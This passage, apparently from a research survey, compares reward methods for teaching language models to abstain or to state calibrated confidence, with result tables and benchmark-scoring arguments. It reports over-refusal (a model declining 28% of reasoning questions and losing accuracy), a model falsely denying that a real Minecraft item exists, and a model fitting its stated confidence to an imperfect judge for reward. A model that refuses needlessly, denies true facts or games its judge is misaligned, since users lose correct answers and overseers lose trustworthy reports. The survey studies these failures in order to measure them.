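Wu and colleagues also trained the model to state its confidence in each step of a solution, so that an interface could highlight the doubtful ones. Training treats the lowest step confidence as the confidence in the whole answer, which encourages the model to identify its weakest step. It requires only the correct final answer, not labels for the steps. The AUROC for individual steps on BeyondAIME rose from 0.617 to 0.788, with GPT-5 judging which steps were right.

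### Better judgement or only more refusals?

A model that declines more often will make fewer errors even if it chooses which questions to decline at random. To tell whether training improved the model's judgement, we have to compare the right answers it lost with the errors it avoided. *KARL* trained Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, a set of real search questions, and tested it on both that set and BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. Each cell below gives the model's percentages right, declined and wrong.

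| Training | Natural Questions | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7, 6.0, 55.3 | 55.8, 0.3, 43.9 |
| Binary reward | 56.3, 0.0, 43.7 | 66.0, 0.0, 34.0 |
| Three-way reward | 34.9, 53.6, 11.5 | 39.0, 57.0, 4.0 |
| *KARL* | 42.7, 40.6, 16.7 | 57.7, 32.8, 9.5 |

The paper emphasizes that its method reduced wrong answers on Natural Questions by 38.6 points and raised accuracy by 4 points compared with the untrained model. But accuracy was 13.6 points lower than with the binary reward. If the binary-reward model declined 40.6% of the questions at random, it would get 33.4% right. If it declined only questions it was going to get wrong, its accuracy would stay at 56.3%. The method's actual accuracy of 42.7% is about two-fifths of the way from random to perfect selection.

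The same calculation for the three-way reward also gives about two-fifths. On this set, the two methods seem to produce models with similar judgement that differ mainly in how often they decline. The comparison is rough, because the models may also differ in how many questions they could answer if forced to.

Huang and colleagues' results on mathematics look more like improved judgement. A version of their Qwen2.5-7B model that learned only to reflect on its reasoning answered every question in the MATH set and got 51.2% right. The model trained with the full method declined 16.5% of the questions and still got 50.9% of the whole set right, so its share of wrong answers fell by about 16 points while its share of right answers barely changed. Errors may be easier to detect in mathematics, because a model can often find a flaw by rereading its working, whereas a wrong date contains no such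 clue.

Abstention can also be wrong when a model claims that something doesn't exist instead of admitting that the information is missing. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 language models on 700 answerable questions about the game Minecraft and 300 about features added after the cut-off date of the documents the models could search. One question was how much protection copper horse armor gives. The answer is 4 points, but the armor was too new to appear in the documents. Qwen3 32B, with its thinking mode on, replied that the item did not exist and would therefore give 0 points.

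Thakur and colleagues count such denials as failures, because the model had no basis for ruling the item out. Without access to documents, switching on the thinking mode significantly reduced correct abstention in 8 of 13 models and raised it in none. Denials most often took the place of correct abstentions. The result for thinking mode changed when the researchers counted denials as abstentions. A reward that accepts any rejection of a question could therefore teach a model to deny things that are true. Larger models answered more accurately, but neither larger nor newer models were better at admitting when they didn't know something.

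### What carries over to fields without a verifier?

All of these rewards depend on whether an answer was right, so in a field without a verifier the developer has to rely on training done in other fields. The model's ranking of its answers carries over better than its level of confidence. On unfamiliar datasets, Damani and colleagues' model ranked its answers about as well as on HotpotQA, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was seven times as high. Wu and colleagues' model shows the same pattern more strongly. This is probably because a model learns roughly how often it is right on the training questions, and that rate can be very different on other questions.

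Abstention also transfers unevenly to new kinds of questions. The model that *KARL* trained on search questions made far fewer errors on biomedical ones too, and kept most of its right answers. But the three-way reward made Llama decline 28.1% of the questions in BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning problems, and its accuracy fell from 64.3% before training to 53.4% after.

A developer could instead use an imperfect verifier in the new field, such as a language model acting as a judge. The calibration reward would then teach the model to predict the judge's verdict. If the judge accepts a share a of right answers and a share b of wrong ones, the best confidence to state is

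pa + (1 − p)b

If the judge accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, the model earns the most reward by stating 27% confidence in an answer that has a 20% chance of being right, which is a small error. If the judge accepts half of all wrong answers, the model earns the most by stating 50% even for an answer that can't be right. Better training would only bring the model's stated confidence closer to the judge's acceptance rate.

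### Do benchmarks undo the gain?

Benchmarks that score only accuracy could undo the gain from abstention rewards. On Natural Questions, a developer who looks only at accuracy would choose the binary-reward model, with 56.3%, over the *KARL* model, with 42.7%. With a one-point penalty for each error, the binary-reward model would score 12.6 and the *KARL* model 26.0, so the developer would choose *KARL*. Kalai and colleagues make this argument for rescoring the main benchmarks, most of which give no credit for "I don't know".

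Rewards for stated confidence are less exposed to this problem because the model still answers every question. On HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues' version was only 0.9 points less accurate than ordinary RLVR. Such a model loses very little on an accuracy benchmark, but its better confidence estimates don't raise its score, so a developer has little reason to preserve them through later training.

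Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the penalty for errors in the benchmark's instructions. That would change what developers aim for, but models may not follow the instruction well. The four finished models they tested still guessed too often, and Wu and colleagues' model didn't learn to adjust even when trained with the same kind of prompt. A benchmark could avoid this problem by asking for a confidence with every answer and scoring it with 2qv − q², which covers all thresholds at once.

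Choosing a single penalty also means judging how much harm an error does, and that choice can change which model scores higher. On Natural Questions, the *KARL* model scores 26.0 and the three-way model 23.4 when each error loses one point. When each error loses three points, *KARL* scores −7.4 and the three-way model 0.4. If a leaderboard listed right, declined and wrong answers separately, a hospital and a trivia app could each apply their own penalty.
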